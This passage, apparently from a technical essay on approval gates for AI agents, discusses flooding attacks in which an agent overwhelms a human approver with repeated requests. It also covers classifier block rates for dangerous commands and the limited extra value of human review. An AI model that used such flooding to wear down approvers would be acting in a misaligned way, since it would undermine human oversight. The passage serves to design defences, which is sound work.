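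The gate must also stop an agent from wearing down the approver with repeated requests. In five of the agent frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues tested, one model response could create 20 pending requests. ASU allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three denials. With a simulated approver, limits like these reduced the success rate of flooding attacks from 100% to between 45% and 60%, which is still high.

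### Whether human approval adds enough

Anthropic's experiment provides the best evidence against relying on people. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted people throughout the work. Approving requests out of habit can also make matters worse, because it creates a record of consent to a harmful action.

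This is a strong argument against asking people to spot danger in a stream of routine commands. It applies less to a rare request that goes to the right person and explains what is missing. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved far fewer unsafe actions when they had better information, although half of the actions they saw were unsafe, a much larger share than in ordinary work. None of these studies tested rare requests to people with real authority over the outcome.

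People also have a role that doesn't depend on spotting danger. Once the maintainer has withdrawn permission to publish, even a perfect classifier can't tell whether the maintainer will grant it again, because the maintainer hasn't decided yet. Programs should therefore handle routine detection, block anything that no approver may authorize, and leave people the decisions they have the authority to make. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the bug-fix release.
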